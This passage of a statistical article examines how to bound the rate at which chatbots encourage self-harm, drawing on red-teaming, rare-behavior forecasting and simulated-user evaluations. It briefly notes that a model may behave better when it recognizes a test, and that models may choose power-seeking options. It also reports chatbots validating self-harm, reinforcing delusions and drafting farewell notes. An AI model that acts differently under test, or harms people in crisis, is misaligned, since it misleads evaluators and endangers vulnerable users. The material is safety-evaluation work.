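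The control also has to be unsafe in a relevant way. If a developer has removed a model's tendency to refuse, nearly any search will find a failure almost immediately. Finding it shows little about whether the red-teamers would catch a chatbot that encourages self-harm only late in a long conversation. A better control would be a model trained to fail on one subtle kind of message, mixed in with normal models so that the red-teamers don't know which one has the fault.

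Even then, Kaur warns, a model that recognizes a test may behave better for the red team than for users. If the control doesn't do this, the team will overestimate its chances of finding failures in the real chatbot.

Measuring the success rate against safe models is even harder, because the team needs a model it already knows to be safe. Kaur suggests using an upper bound on that rate instead, which can only understate the evidence from a failed search. If the team knows that it succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and at most half of safe ones, a failed search is at most one-fifth as likely with an unsafe model as with a safe one. If the chance that the model is unsafe was 50 percent before the search, it falls to 17 percent or less.

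Red-teamers usually adapt as they go, which limits how many trials they can count. If an expert sends 100 messages, changing each in response to the previous reply, Kaur counts this as one trial because the messages are not independent. A second trial must start again with a different person, or a different random seed for an automated search, and use nothing from the first. Kaur thinks counting every message as a trial is the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the method in their own favor.

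Suppose ten red-teamers each send 100 messages, and none of them finds a failure. If they did not exchange ideas, this counts as ten independent trials, which gives an upper bound of 26 percent on the chance that another red-teamer of the same kind would succeed. Treating the 1,000 replies as independent would wrongly give an upper bound of 1 in 334 on the failure rate. The 26 percent bound does not apply to how often the chatbot fails with users.

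### Estimating the kinds of failure nobody has found

A search that does find failures can also provide evidence about those it missed. The statistician I. J. Good published the basic method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Suppose a search sends *n* messages, and *f*₁ kinds of failure turn up exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next message will reveal a new kind is

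*f*₁/*n*.

To see why, imagine setting aside one of the *n* messages at random. The chance that its result is the only one of its kind, and therefore new compared with the rest, is *f*₁/*n*. The next message from the same source should have about the same chance of producing a new kind of result.

For example, suppose an automated search sends 100,000 messages and finds 60 failures, which reviewers sort into 12 kinds. Five of the kinds appear only once, so the estimated chance of a new kind on the next message is 5 in 100,000, or 1 in 20,000. If the developer fixed all 12 kinds perfectly and changed nothing else, the chatbot would still fail on about 1 in 20,000 such messages, five times the limit. The estimate is rough, because the count of five could easily have been three or eight by chance.

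*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies this method to fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find faults. Ecologists use the same statistics to estimate how many species they missed in a rainforest survey, and Böhme treats each input as an individual organism and each kind of program behavior as a species. In tests on six programs, totaling more than eight months of running time, the estimates had reasonably low bias and became more accurate as the number of inputs grew.

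The method can give an estimate even if the search has found no faults, because it can count every kind of behavior, including harmless ones. A new kind of fault would also be a new kind of behavior, so the chance of seeing any new kind of behavior is a cautious estimate of the chance of seeing a new kind of fault. For a chatbot, reviewers could sort all replies into kinds, such as replies that suggest a hotline or ask whether the user is safe. If 30 kinds each appeared exactly once in 300,000 replies, the estimated chance that the next reply would be of a new kind would be 30 in 300,000, or 1 in 10,000.

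The estimate is harder to apply to chatbots because people have to decide which replies belong together, while a computer can identify exactly which path an input takes through a program. If reviewers use three broad categories, it is likely that none will appear just once, which makes the estimate zero. If they count every different wording as a separate category, almost every reply is new and the estimate is close to 100 percent. The result is informative only if reviewers fix their categories before the test and can explain why a reply that encourages self-harm would not fit into a harmless category.

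The estimate also assumes that the chance of finding each kind of failure stays the same during the search. Red-teamers break this assumption when they pursue an approach that has just worked. The fuzzing tool that Böhme tested also adapts to what it finds, and the estimates still improved with more inputs, but the same may not hold for human red-teamers.

Even a perfect estimate applies only to further searching of the same kind. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits the estimate to attackers whose resources and tools are no better than the tester's. It can cover those attackers because they are also looking for faults. People in crisis aren't trying to make a chatbot fail, and their messages may cause failures that no red-teamer would think to look for.

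### Forecasting the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, work from prompts that have not yet produced a failure. They estimate each prompt's failure probability, which may be tiny, and study how the highest probability grows as the number of prompts increases. Let *Q*(*n*) be the failure probability that only 1 in *n* prompts exceeds, which is roughly that of the riskiest among *n* prompts. The forecast assumes that, for large *n*,

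−ln *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*d*),

where *C* and *d* are positive constants. Taking logarithms again turns this into a straight line, which the researchers fit to the ten riskiest prompts in a small test and extend to larger numbers. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts leads to a failure once in 100,000 (10^5) replies, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in 10,000 (10^4). The exponent falls from 5 to 4, or by a fifth, when the number of prompts grows tenfold. If it keeps falling by a fifth with each tenfold increase, it would be 3.2 for 10,000 prompts and 2.56 for 100,000, so the riskiest prompt would fail about once in 1,600 replies and once in 360, respectively. The probability keeps rising, but by a smaller factor each time, and can't exceed 100 percent.

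Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure when a chatbot replies once to each of *n* prompts. If each prompt's probability of failure is small, this chance is about 1 − *e*^(−*nθ*), where *θ* is the average failure rate. So a forecast 63 percent chance of at least one failure in 100,000 replies corresponds to an average failure rate of 1 in 100,000.

The main tests used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each substance, made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of them, and compared the forecasts with results for much larger numbers of prompts. They tested four Anthropic models and compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the prompts' scores rather than only the highest. The table gives their average errors as factors, converted from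 a logarithmic scale.

| What they forecast | Typical error of their method | Typical error of the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of the riskiest prompt | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen failure probability | Factor of 6 to 7 | Factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 prompts | Factor of 20 | Factor of 320 |

The method is much better than the simpler one, but an error of a factor of 20 or 50 is too large for deciding whether a chatbot meets a limit. It underestimated the risk from the riskiest prompt 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the simpler method, so it erred on the safe side more often. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary of the paper, highlights that 86 percent of forecasts from 900 to 90,000 prompts were within a factor of ten. In the main test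 of the riskiest prompt, 72 percent of forecasts were that close. If the average error of a factor of 50 covers the same forecasts, the other 28 percent were typically off by a factor of more than 3,000.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating replies. In a smaller test, the researchers collected at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts and checked them for a telltale keyword. The typical error for the riskiest prompt was only a factor of about 1.5, but many of these prompts led to failures often enough that the researchers could count them directly.

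They also forecast how likely a model was to choose power-seeking or similar options on multiple-choice questions. For the riskiest of many sets of background instructions, their forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. When no instructions in the small test had made the bad option more likely than the good one, the average errors were 14 points for their method and 18 for the simpler one. Their method's advantage was smaller in these cases, which most resemble a safety test that finds no failures.

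None of the tests concerned self-harm, and applying the method to it would be difficult. A chatbot can encourage self-harm in countless ways, so the probability of one sentence is of little use, and testers would have to collect many replies to each prompt. If a chatbot fails once in 100,000 replies, 100 replies to each of 1,000 prompts would produce about one failure, but the method needs failure probabilities for ten prompts. Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling as a way to estimate these probabilities with less computation, and Angell and colleagues have since used it for harmful requests.

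The forecasts may be more useful for planning a search. In one experiment, the researchers used them to choose between a cheap model that could write many prompts and an expensive one that could write fewer but better ones. They chose the right model 63 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for always making the more common choice. When the choice changed the riskiest prompt's failure probability by more than a factor of 100, they were right 79 percent of the time.

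Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they started with.1,000 test prompts would have to be extrapolated 10,000-fold to cover the roughly 10 million relevant messages that ChatGPT might receive in a week. They also assumed that the test prompts and the real messages come from the same distribution, and suggested using past conversations or a small trial release to make this so. Even in a perfectly random sample of 1,000 prompts, a kind of message that makes up 0.1 percent of relevant messages has a 37 percent chance of not appearing. If that kind is much riskier than the rest, the forecast can be far too low.

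## Why can a low average hide a high rate among vulnerable users?

The overall failure rate is an average over all relevant messages, so it can stay low while a small group of users faces a much higher rate. If group *i* sends a share *w*ᵢ of the relevant messages and the chatbot fails on a share *r*ᵢ of them, the overall rate is

*θ* = Σ *w*ᵢ × *r*ᵢ.

In the earlier example of stratified sampling, 1 percent of relevant messages had a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and the rest had a rate of 1 in a million. If that 1 percent comes from one vulnerable group, the average rate is about 1 in 91,000 and the group's rate is 91 times the average. If the group's share grows to 5 percent of relevant messages, perhaps because the company starts to advertise the chatbot as someone to talk to, the average rises to about 1 in 19,600, which is 4.6 times as high, even though the model hasn't changed.

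A limit on the average also limits each group's rate. No group can have more failures than the total, so *r*ᵢ can't exceed *θ*/*w*ᵢ. If the average is 1 in 100,000, a group that sends 1 percent of relevant messages could face a rate of up to 1 in 1,000, and a group that sends 0.1 percent could face up to 1 in 100. With 10 million relevant messages a week, the second group would send 10,000 of them and could receive all 100 failures the limit allows.

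### Carrying a result from a test to real use

These limits apply if the tester has a random sample of real messages. Kaur points out that when the test messages come from somewhere else, a test with no failures puts no upper bound on the failure rate in real use, unless the tester adds an assumption about how the test messages relate to real ones. If a chatbot fails only in conversations of more than 100 messages, and the test includes no conversations that long, it will find no failures however large it is.

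Kaur also compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. On two measures of similarity, the test prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 against each other but less than 0.06 against the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how much the test prompts differ from messages sent by people in crisis. A similarity score also can't be converted into a difference in failure rates.

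One assumption that does allow a conversion is that no case is more than *M* times as common in real use as in the test. With *p*(*x*), *q*(*x*) and *f*(*x*) as in importance sampling,

*θ* in real use = Σ *q*(*x*) × [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × *f*(*x*) ≤ *M* × *θ* in the test.

After *n* clean tests, the upper bound for real use is therefore 3*M*/*n*. If *M* is 50, 300,000 clean tests give an upper bound of only 1 in 2,000, and lowering it to 1 in 100,000 takes about 15 million. Testers need this many because they know only the largest possible weight, not the weight of each case, and have to assume that any failures would carry the largest.

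Most real messages are unique, so *M* has to compare kinds of conversation rather than single messages. An outsider can get a rough value for *M* without data from real use by spreading the test over many kinds. DistressBench, for example, has at least 20 of its 718 conversations on each of 23 kinds of crisis. Even if every real conversation were of the same kind, that kind would be at most 36 times as common in real use as in the test. But 718 conversations without a failure would then give an upper bound as high as 15 percent on the failure rate in real use. The argument also assumes that every real conversation belongs to one of the 23 kinds, and that the chatbot fails as often on the test's examples of a kind as on real ones.

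Only the developer, or an auditor with access to its users' conversations, could check those assumptions. Transluce used anonymized information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people use their chatbots for mental health support to make its simulated conversations more realistic. That should bring the distribution of simulated conversations closer to that of real ones, but it doesn't give a value of *M*. To estimate *M*, reviewers would have to sort a random sample of real conversations into kinds and compare each kind's share with its share in the test.

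Some real messages won't fit any of the test's kinds. If they make up a share *u* of the total, and the chatbot might fail on all of them, the bound becomes *M* × *θ* + *u*. To show that *u* alone is below 1 in 100,000, reviewers would have to sort about 300,000 real messages without finding one that didn't fit. The company might as well test the chatbot on those messages directly. A smaller sample is enough only if the company has other reasons to think that the chatbot handles unfamiliar messages well.

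### Risk over a long conversation

Someone in crisis may talk to a chatbot for hours, and the risk adds up with each reply. If each reply independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in 200 replies is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰, or about 2 percent. To keep the risk for the whole conversation below 1 in 100,000, the risk per reply would have to be below 1 in 20 million.

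This figure could be lower or higher if failures are not independent of each other. If they come in runs of ten, the same number of bad replies would affect only about 0.2 percent of conversations. If the risk is ten times as high in the second hundred replies as in the first, because the chatbot builds on a conversation that is already going wrong, about 10 percent of conversations would contain a failure.

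*TAF-MED* (2026) shows both effects in a medical test where users said they intended to treat themselves. Of 4,000 conversations with several models, 26.4 percent had an unsafe first reply, 63.0 percent an unsafe second reply and 53.1 percent an unsafe third. In all, 71.6 percent contained at least one unsafe reply. If the failures had been independent, that figure would have been 87 percent, so they clustered in the same conversations, but the total was still far above the 26.4 percent for first replies. A test that graded only the last reply, as DistressBench does, would have reported 53.1 percent.

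Safe first replies also did not reliably predict safe later ones. Of the conversations that began safely, 61.4 percent turned unsafe. The rate ranged from 24.4 percent for Grok 4.3 to 96.2 percent for the worst model, which had given fewer unsafe first replies than GPT-5.4 Mini.

*FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy, found an even stronger pattern. Its judge model quoted the sentence that showed each failure most clearly, and only 6 percent of those sentences were in the first of the chatbot's five replies. For the most severe failures, the figure was 1 percent. Some failures may have begun before the quoted sentence, and the simulated users applied more pressure as the conversation went on, so real conversations may deteriorate less. Still, excessive agreement could plausibly lead a chatbot to encourage self-harm, and a test with single messages would have missed nearly all of the excessive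 agreement found here.

Even tests with several messages are short compared with some of the cases that have raised concern. According to *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), existing tests of this kind typically run for three to ten turns (a turn is one message and its reply), while a Belgian case involving a chatbot called Eliza developed over six weeks.

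### Single messages and whole conversations

Developers' own results show a large gap between scores on single messages and scores on conversations. In December 2025, Anthropic published both for suicide and self-harm, along with results from a third test that began in the middle of a conversation.

| Appropriate responses | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
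| Whole conversations | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Real conversations that had already drifted | 36% | 73% | 91% |

The oldest model looked almost as good as the newest on single messages, but in whole conversations it fell short more than three times as often as Opus 4.5.

The gap could appear even if the models didn't get worse as conversations went on. If Opus 4.5 had a 1.4 percent chance of a bad reply to every message, about 13 percent of ten-reply conversations would contain at least one, which is close to the 14 percent that Anthropic found. Anthropic didn't report how long its conversations were, and it graded them on more than harm, including whether the model asked clarifying questions and offered help without being overbearing. On Rein and colleagues' DistressBench, models scored 0.742 on single messages and 0.685 on conversations, and the researchers also could not tell whether the conversations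 were harder, the criteria stricter or the models worse after several turns.

For the third test, Anthropic used real conversations that users had shared through its feedback button, in which older Claude models had sometimes responded badly. The newer model had to continue each conversation as if the earlier replies were its own. This makes it harder to change course, because models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written. The test measures recovery, and Anthropic cautions that it doesn't show how often a conversation goes wrong from the start. A complete estimate would need both, because the chance that a conversation drifts and stays off course is the chance of drifting multiplied by the chance of not recovering.

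OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its latest models stayed more than 95 percent reliable in deliberately difficult long conversations. The chart published with that figure covers requests for self-harm instructions, so the result may not apply to encouragement. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm "improved by 50%", but doesn't give the rate before or after. If the share of safe responses rose by half, it was at most two thirds before the change, and it could have risen from 40 to 60 percent or from 60 to 90.

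Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives more recent figures for both the bare model and the app with its hidden instructions. A conversation counts as appropriate only if the model behaved well throughout.

| Model | Single messages, bare model | Conversations, bare model | Single messages, app | Conversations, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 99.3% | 60% ± 14 | 100% | 94% ± 7 |
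| Opus 5 | 99.3% | 69% ± 9 | 100% | 90% ± 9 |
| Sonnet 5 | 98.8% | 63% ± 10 | 99.8% | 90% ± 6 |
| Fable 5 | 99.3% | 58% ± 14 | 99.9% | 100% |

Anthropic has changed its tests since Opus 4.5 scored 86 percent, so these models are not necessarily worse. Later in September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described the model's mental health results as comparable to those of Opus 5.

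Compounding is a less likely explanation of the gap for Fable 5.1. If each reply had a 0.7 percent chance of being bad, a conversation would need about 73 replies to have a 40 percent chance of containing a bad one. The rest of the gap could come from broader grading criteria, the simulated users or a real decline in the model's behavior during a conversation. Anthropic's reviewers did see some decline across its harmful-request tests, where the model sometimes loosened a limit it had already set.

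The app's instructions made a big difference, so testing the model without them can greatly overstate the app's failure rate. But Fable 5's perfect score in the app is weak evidence that failures are rare. If the margins in the table are 95 percent intervals, they correspond to about 50 independent conversations for the Fable models. Finding no failures in 50 conversations only puts an upper bound of about 1 in 17 on the failure rate.

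Most of the inappropriate conversations probably did not include encouragement, but Anthropic describes one weakness that comes close to it. Fable 5.1 sometimes implicitly validated self-harm as a way of coping, in replies that otherwise discouraged it and pointed to human support. Anthropic considers this undesirable in any context and changed the app's instructions, which partly solved the problem.

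### Other differences that matter

People in distress often hint at it instead of saying it. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports on a test by the company Mpathic. Fifty clinicians designed 300 role plays about suicide for the test, each 10 to 15 turns long. The leading chatbots mostly avoided dangerous answers but had trouble when the signs of risk were subtle or emerged slowly.

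*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) measured how much one model's replies depend on what the person discloses. In the study, 43 therapists and trainees played fictional clients who revealed seven risk factors, one per message, to the open model OLMo-2-32b. The estimated chance that the model's first reply named the danger was 85 percent if the client mentioned past self-injury, but 27 percent if the client mentioned past suicidal thoughts. The model was also far less likely to name a specific service, such as a crisis line, when the client expressed hopelessness than when they disclosed a suicide attempt.

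As clients disclosed more, the model pointed out the danger more often but invited them to keep talking less often. For a client who mentioned past self-injury, the chance of such an invitation fell from about 5 percent in the first reply to 0.8 percent in the seventh. Neither behavior encourages self-harm, but the study shows that a longer conversation can improve one part of a chatbot's response and worsen another.

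An average can also hide a high rate in one language. Anthropic's single-message scores combine seven languages. If each supplied a seventh of the messages, the 0.7 percent of bad replies from Fable 5.1's bare model could mean 0.7 percent in every language, or 4.9 percent in one and none in the others. Few of the tests in languages other than English are about self-harm. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, the median score fell from about 9.5 to 5.5 over three turns. Without the same test in English, nobody can tell how much of that drop was due to the language.

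*Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) found that models' rankings changed between single messages and conversations. GLM-4-32B ranked first on conversations but sixth on single messages, where it had negative scores on 12 of 15 items about commercial exploitation of minors, attempts to move them to private channels, and labor rights. A company also can't calculate a rate for minors it doesn't know about. Anthropic requires users of its app to be adults and closes accounts that it confirms belong to minors, so the minors who remain are mostly those who have hidden their age. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra applies its limits for under-18s more consistently than an earlier model, but this only protects users whom the system treats as under 18.

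When a chatbot has memory, a test case may need to span several conversations. A user may show signs of suicidal intent in one conversation and ask a harmless-looking question in another, and the danger is clear only when the two are considered together. OpenAI now has a model write short notes about such signs, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations for a limited time. In tests that covered several conversations, safe responses about suicide and self-harm improved by 39 percent. A test that starts each conversation with no history includes no such cases, so its result can't be extended to them with any value of *M*.

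Users in crisis may also end up talking to a different model. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had begun to move sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. A test of the original model could then overstate the risk to users whose distress the system detects, but still be accurate for users whose distress it misses.

### An average, or a limit for each group

A regulator could set a limit on the average rate of replies that encourage self-harm, on the rate in each of several named groups, or on the rate in every group above a certain size. The table gives the number of independent replies, none of them encouraging self-harm, needed to support a rate below 1 in 100,000 with 95 percent confidence.

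| Standard | Sample | Clean replies needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all relevant messages | Random | 300,000 |
| Worst of ten named groups | Random within each group | 3 million |
| Separate bounds for ten named groups, all correct at once | Random within each group | 5.3 million |
| Any group that sends at least 1 percent of relevant messages | Random | 30 million |

To bound the rate in the worst of ten groups with 95 percent confidence, a tester needs 300,000 clean replies from each group, but doesn't need to add more to account for the number of groups. If one group's rate is above the limit, its test has less than a 5 percent chance of being clean, regardless of the results for the other nine. Giving each group a separate bound takes more replies, because any of the ten bounds could be wrong. To have 95 percent confidence in all of them together, the tester can allow each a 0.5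 percent risk of error, which raises the number of clean replies needed from 300,000 to 530,000 per group.

The last standard also protects groups that nobody has named. If the average is below 1 in 10 million, the limit *θ*/*w*ᵢ implies that no group with at least 1 percent of the messages can have a rate above 1 in 100,000. The standard needs a minimum group size because otherwise the worst group would be a single message that always causes a failure.

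Combining categories quickly produces many groups. Three age bands, seven languages, three conversation lengths, open or indirect signs, and chats with or without memory make 252 combinations. Testing them all at 300,000 replies each would take about 76 million replies. A regulator would have to choose a few groups or accept a looser limit for each. With the same 300,000 replies in total, ten groups with 30,000 clean replies each would support a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the rate in the worst group.

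That design weakens the bound on the average unless the groups are equally large. If one group sends 91 percent of relevant messages but gets 10 percent of the tests, *M* is 9.1 and the bound on the average weakens to about 1 in 11,000. A company that wants to support both claims needs to run extra tests for the largest group.

The average rate is the right figure for estimating how many people a chatbot harms in total, since a worst-group rate ignores the size of the group. But a person deciding whether a chatbot is safe for a suicidal 15-year-old needs the rate for similar users. A claim that a chatbot "almost never" encourages self-harm should therefore include separate bounds on the rate for a few vulnerable groups selected before the test, even if those bounds are ten or a hundred times looser than the bound on the average.

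## Can simulated users stand in for people in crisis?

Many testers study how a chatbot treats suicidal people by having it talk to a simulated user, a language model that plays a person in crisis. They do this because the most direct test, recruiting suicidal people to talk to the chatbot, would be unethical when it might encourage them to harm themselves.

### How a simulated conversation works

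A tester first writes a persona, which describes a person's history, state of mind, writing style, what they want from the chatbot, and what they would reveal only if asked. The persona might be a student who has failed his exams, has told nobody, and starts by asking for help with an email to his university. A language model receives this description as instructions and writes the first message. The chatbot replies, the model writes the student's next message, and they continue for perhaps ten turns. A judge model then grades the transcript.

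Because the replies vary, testers usually run each persona several times. They can also try the same personas on many chatbots. Transluce considers this a major advantage, since no two real users have the same conversation. A somewhat unrealistic persona is unrealistic for every chatbot, so the test may still show which one behaves better. The failure rates themselves depend much more on whether the personas resemble real users.

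### Transluce's evaluation

For its August 2026 evaluation, Transluce created 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and designed many of them as difficult edge cases. These users had 50,000 conversations with 77 model variants that eight developers released between May 2024 and July 2026. The conversations average about 20 messages, half of them from the chatbot.

Judge models graded the chatbots on 14 behaviors, which Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts from organizations such as the American Psychological Association and Crisis Text Line. Half of these behaviors have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. The others are more exploratory, and Transluce added them as it noticed them during the evaluation.

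Transluce checked its simulated users and judges with human labeling, automated diagnostics and anonymized data about real traffic. Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supplied this data by scanning users' chats over a set period and sending Transluce anonymized patterns, but not the conversations themselves. Transluce has published the transcripts, personas, grading criteria, a dataset on real usage and a template of its legal agreements with the companies. Outsiders can check much of the work, but they have to trust the companies' summaries of users' chats.

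The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they improved in other ways too. They reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36 percent of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82 percent for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. They also connected users with human support more often.

Many of the remaining problems, such as helping with farewell notes, arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios, "Models aren't great at detecting that, and they'll still help with the task."

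OpenAI told Axios that the report "shows encouraging progress", and Anthropic said that such reports show where its safeguards hold up and where they can improve. Schwettmann was more cautious and expects there will always be some failures.

Transluce also had special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to compare their apps with the programming interfaces that most testers use. It found that models were not generally safer in the apps, apart from the banners with crisis resources that the apps display. This is surprising because Anthropic measured a large improvement in its own app. The findings may both be right, because Transluce generalized across developers and behaviors, while Anthropic tested its own models against its own criteria. Testers can't assume either way whether an app is safer than the model behind it.

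### What a clean result would bound

If Transluce split its conversations evenly, each variant had about 650. Counting the published transcripts would give the exact number for each variant. If the 650 conversations were independent and none contained a failure, the upper bound on the variant's failure rate would be 0.46 percent, or 1 in 217 conversations. A single failure would raise the bound to about 1 in 137.

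But 650 conversations with 157 personas is about four per persona, and conversations with the same persona are related. If the correlation between them is 0.1, the design effect is about 1.3, and the upper bound on the failure rate after a test with no failures rises to 1 in 165. In the worst case, the 650 conversations are only as informative as 157 independent ones, and the bound is 1 in 53.

These rates are per conversation, while the limit of 1 in 100,000 is per reply. If each conversation has about ten replies, and each bad conversation contains one bad reply, the limit is 1 bad conversation in 10,000. The bound of 1 in 217 is 46 times as high, and the bound of 1 in 53 is 189 times as high. To bring the bound down to the limit, a tester would need about 30,000 conversations with no bad replies, each with a different persona. Testing all 77 variants would take about 2.3 million.

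Language models could generate 2.3 million conversations at a manageable cost. It would be harder to find 30,000 personas that differ from one another as much as real people do. A tester could ask a language model to write them, but if the model kept reusing the same few life stories, the effective number of personas would be far smaller.

Pooling the variants does not solve the problem, because the bound of about 1 in 17,000 for 50,000 clean conversations would apply only to the average of the 77 variants. A single variant's rate could be 77 times as high, which brings its bound back to 1 in 217.

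A run of 650 conversations with no failures would practically rule out a failure rate of 5 percent. But a model that failed in 1 in 1,000 conversations would still have a 52 percent chance of completing that run without one.

A company could plausibly argue that its chatbot encourages self-harm less often with real users than with Transluce's edge cases, because real users are easier to handle. But that depends on whether the personas include the kinds of user the chatbot fails with.

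### Three tests, three kinds of result

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a more adversarial test, called SIM-VAIL. The test used 30 user profiles, each combining one of five psychological vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with one of six things a user might want, such as permission to do something risky or emotional dependence on the chatbot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each user, with instructions to stay in character while steering the chatbot towards a safety failure. A conversation ended when Sonnet judged that it had succeeded, or after ten turns. Sonnet played each profile three times with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations, or 90 per chatbot.

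Another model rated each conversation from 1 (no concerning behavior) to 10 (clearly harmful). The ratings were highest for users with psychosis or mania, and they rose as conversations went on. They were significantly lower when the researchers ran conversations with psychologically healthy users who wanted the same six things.

The researchers were looking for a pattern in which a chatbot's supportive behavior feeds the user's problem. An earlier version of the paper, *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (2026), gives an example for depression. The user expresses hopelessness, the chatbot calls withdrawing from others understandable, and the user feels validated but withdraws further. This can happen without any single reply encouraging self-harm.

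Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average rating, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest. Except for Grok, newer models were generally better than older ones from the same company. The companies have since released newer models. If the ratings are whole numbers, an average of 1.02 means at most about two of Sonnet's 90 conversations were rated above the minimum. But even 90 flawless conversations would not rule out a failure rate of 1 in 30.

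DistressBench, a test by Rein and colleagues at Scale AI, sends each chatbot the same clinician-written messages regardless of its replies, rather than having a model play the user. This makes the comparison between chatbots cleaner, but the user can't become more desperate after a cold reply or open up after a kind one. Of the 718 conversations, 299 have one user message and nearly all the others have three.

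The conversations average about ten criteria each. The best model, Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4 percent of the weighted criteria, and the median model met 71.4 percent. Replies that clinicians wrote or edited met 98.7 percent, though the clinicians could see the criteria as they worked. The median model met 98.2 percent of the criteria for not moralizing but only 46.0 percent of those for calming the situation.

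| | Transluce | Weilnhammer and colleagues | Rein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the user's messages | A model playing one of 157 personas | A model playing one of 30 profiles and trying to cause a failure | Clinicians and crisis counselors, in advance |
| Chatbot replies per conversation | About 10 on average | Up to 10 | 1, or usually 3 |
| Conversations per model | About 650 | 90 | 718, run three times |
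| What the graders measure | How often each of 14 behaviors occurs | How concerning the behavior is, from 1 to 10 | Share of weighted criteria that the last reply meets |
| Main result | Newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide | Concerning behavior was widespread, but less so in newer models | The median model met 71.4% of the criteria |
| Upper bound if no conversation contained encouragement | 1 in 217 | 1 in 30 | 1 in 240 |
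| The same, if only distinct personas or scripts count | 1 in 53 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 240 |

The last two rows are hypothetical and apply only to conversations like those in each test. DistressBench has the lowest bounds because it has the most distinct scripts. Each script counts once in both of its bounds, although the researchers ran each script three times.

### Why the headlines disagree

Axios reported Transluce's results under the headline "Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk". Six weeks later, the TIME article *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) described research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to resources. Rein and colleagues found the same pattern.

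These headlines are compatible because they describe different events. Suppose a user hints that her family would be better off without her. The chatbot responds warmly, disagrees, and urges her to call a friend tonight, but doesn't name a crisis line. Transluce's judges would find no endorsement of suicide, and might credit the chatbot with connecting her to human support. In DistressBench, the same reply would lose points if the clinician had asked for a particular crisis line. In SIM-VAIL, it would probably score low on concerning behavior.

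A missed step is also often milder than it sounds. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations in which a model recognized the crisis but missed a step toward help. The model still offered some route to human help in 94.5 percent of them, and it named a crisis line or emergency service in 77 percent. Models missed a step in 35.3 percent of the conversations where they recognized the crisis, so the 5.5 percent with no route to human help amount to about 2 percent of all conversations where the model recognized the crisis. An app's banner might supply the missing crisis line in some cases, but DistressBench tests models without the app.

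Part of the gap comes from disagreement between the models and the clinicians about what makes a good reply. When a model had failed a criterion, the researchers showed it two replies, its own and one that met the criterion, and asked which was better to send. They then revealed the criterion and asked which reply met it. For 85 percent of the lost points, the model could identify the reply that met the criterion but had not preferred it. The models may have poor judgment, or the clinicians may have asked for too much in a single reply. Rein and colleagues leave that question to clinicians.

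The scoring also favors long replies. Muse Spark 1.2's median reply was 747 words, compared with 320 across all models, and adjusting for length moves it from first place to seventh. Some of that length is useful, since a safety plan takes space, but someone in acute distress may not read a reply that long.

None of the three main results shows how often a chatbot encourages self-harm. Transluce's result comes closest, but its phrase "endorsed or facilitated" also covers practical help.

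### Whom the personas leave out

Simulated users can only have the problems their designers thought to include. In the *Peer Review File* that Nature Medicine published for SIM-VAIL (2026), one anonymous reviewer objected that the user profiles describe the "core features" of each condition, while real people express the same condition differently depending on gender, ethnicity, education and many other factors. Suicidal thinking is not a separate category among SIM-VAIL's five vulnerabilities, although one of its ratings covers poor responses to self-harm.

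Transluce has more personas, but 157 is still few compared with the 1.5 million or more people who may show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent on ChatGPT each week. Each persona would have to represent about 10,000 of them. Even if Transluce had drawn its personas at random from real users, a group that makes up 1 percent of those users would have had a 21 percent chance of not appearing. Designers can do better than random sampling by deliberately including rare groups, but they can only include the groups they know about.

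Real usage data can reveal kinds of conversation that designers had not imagined, but it leaves out users whose indirect hints the companies' detectors miss.

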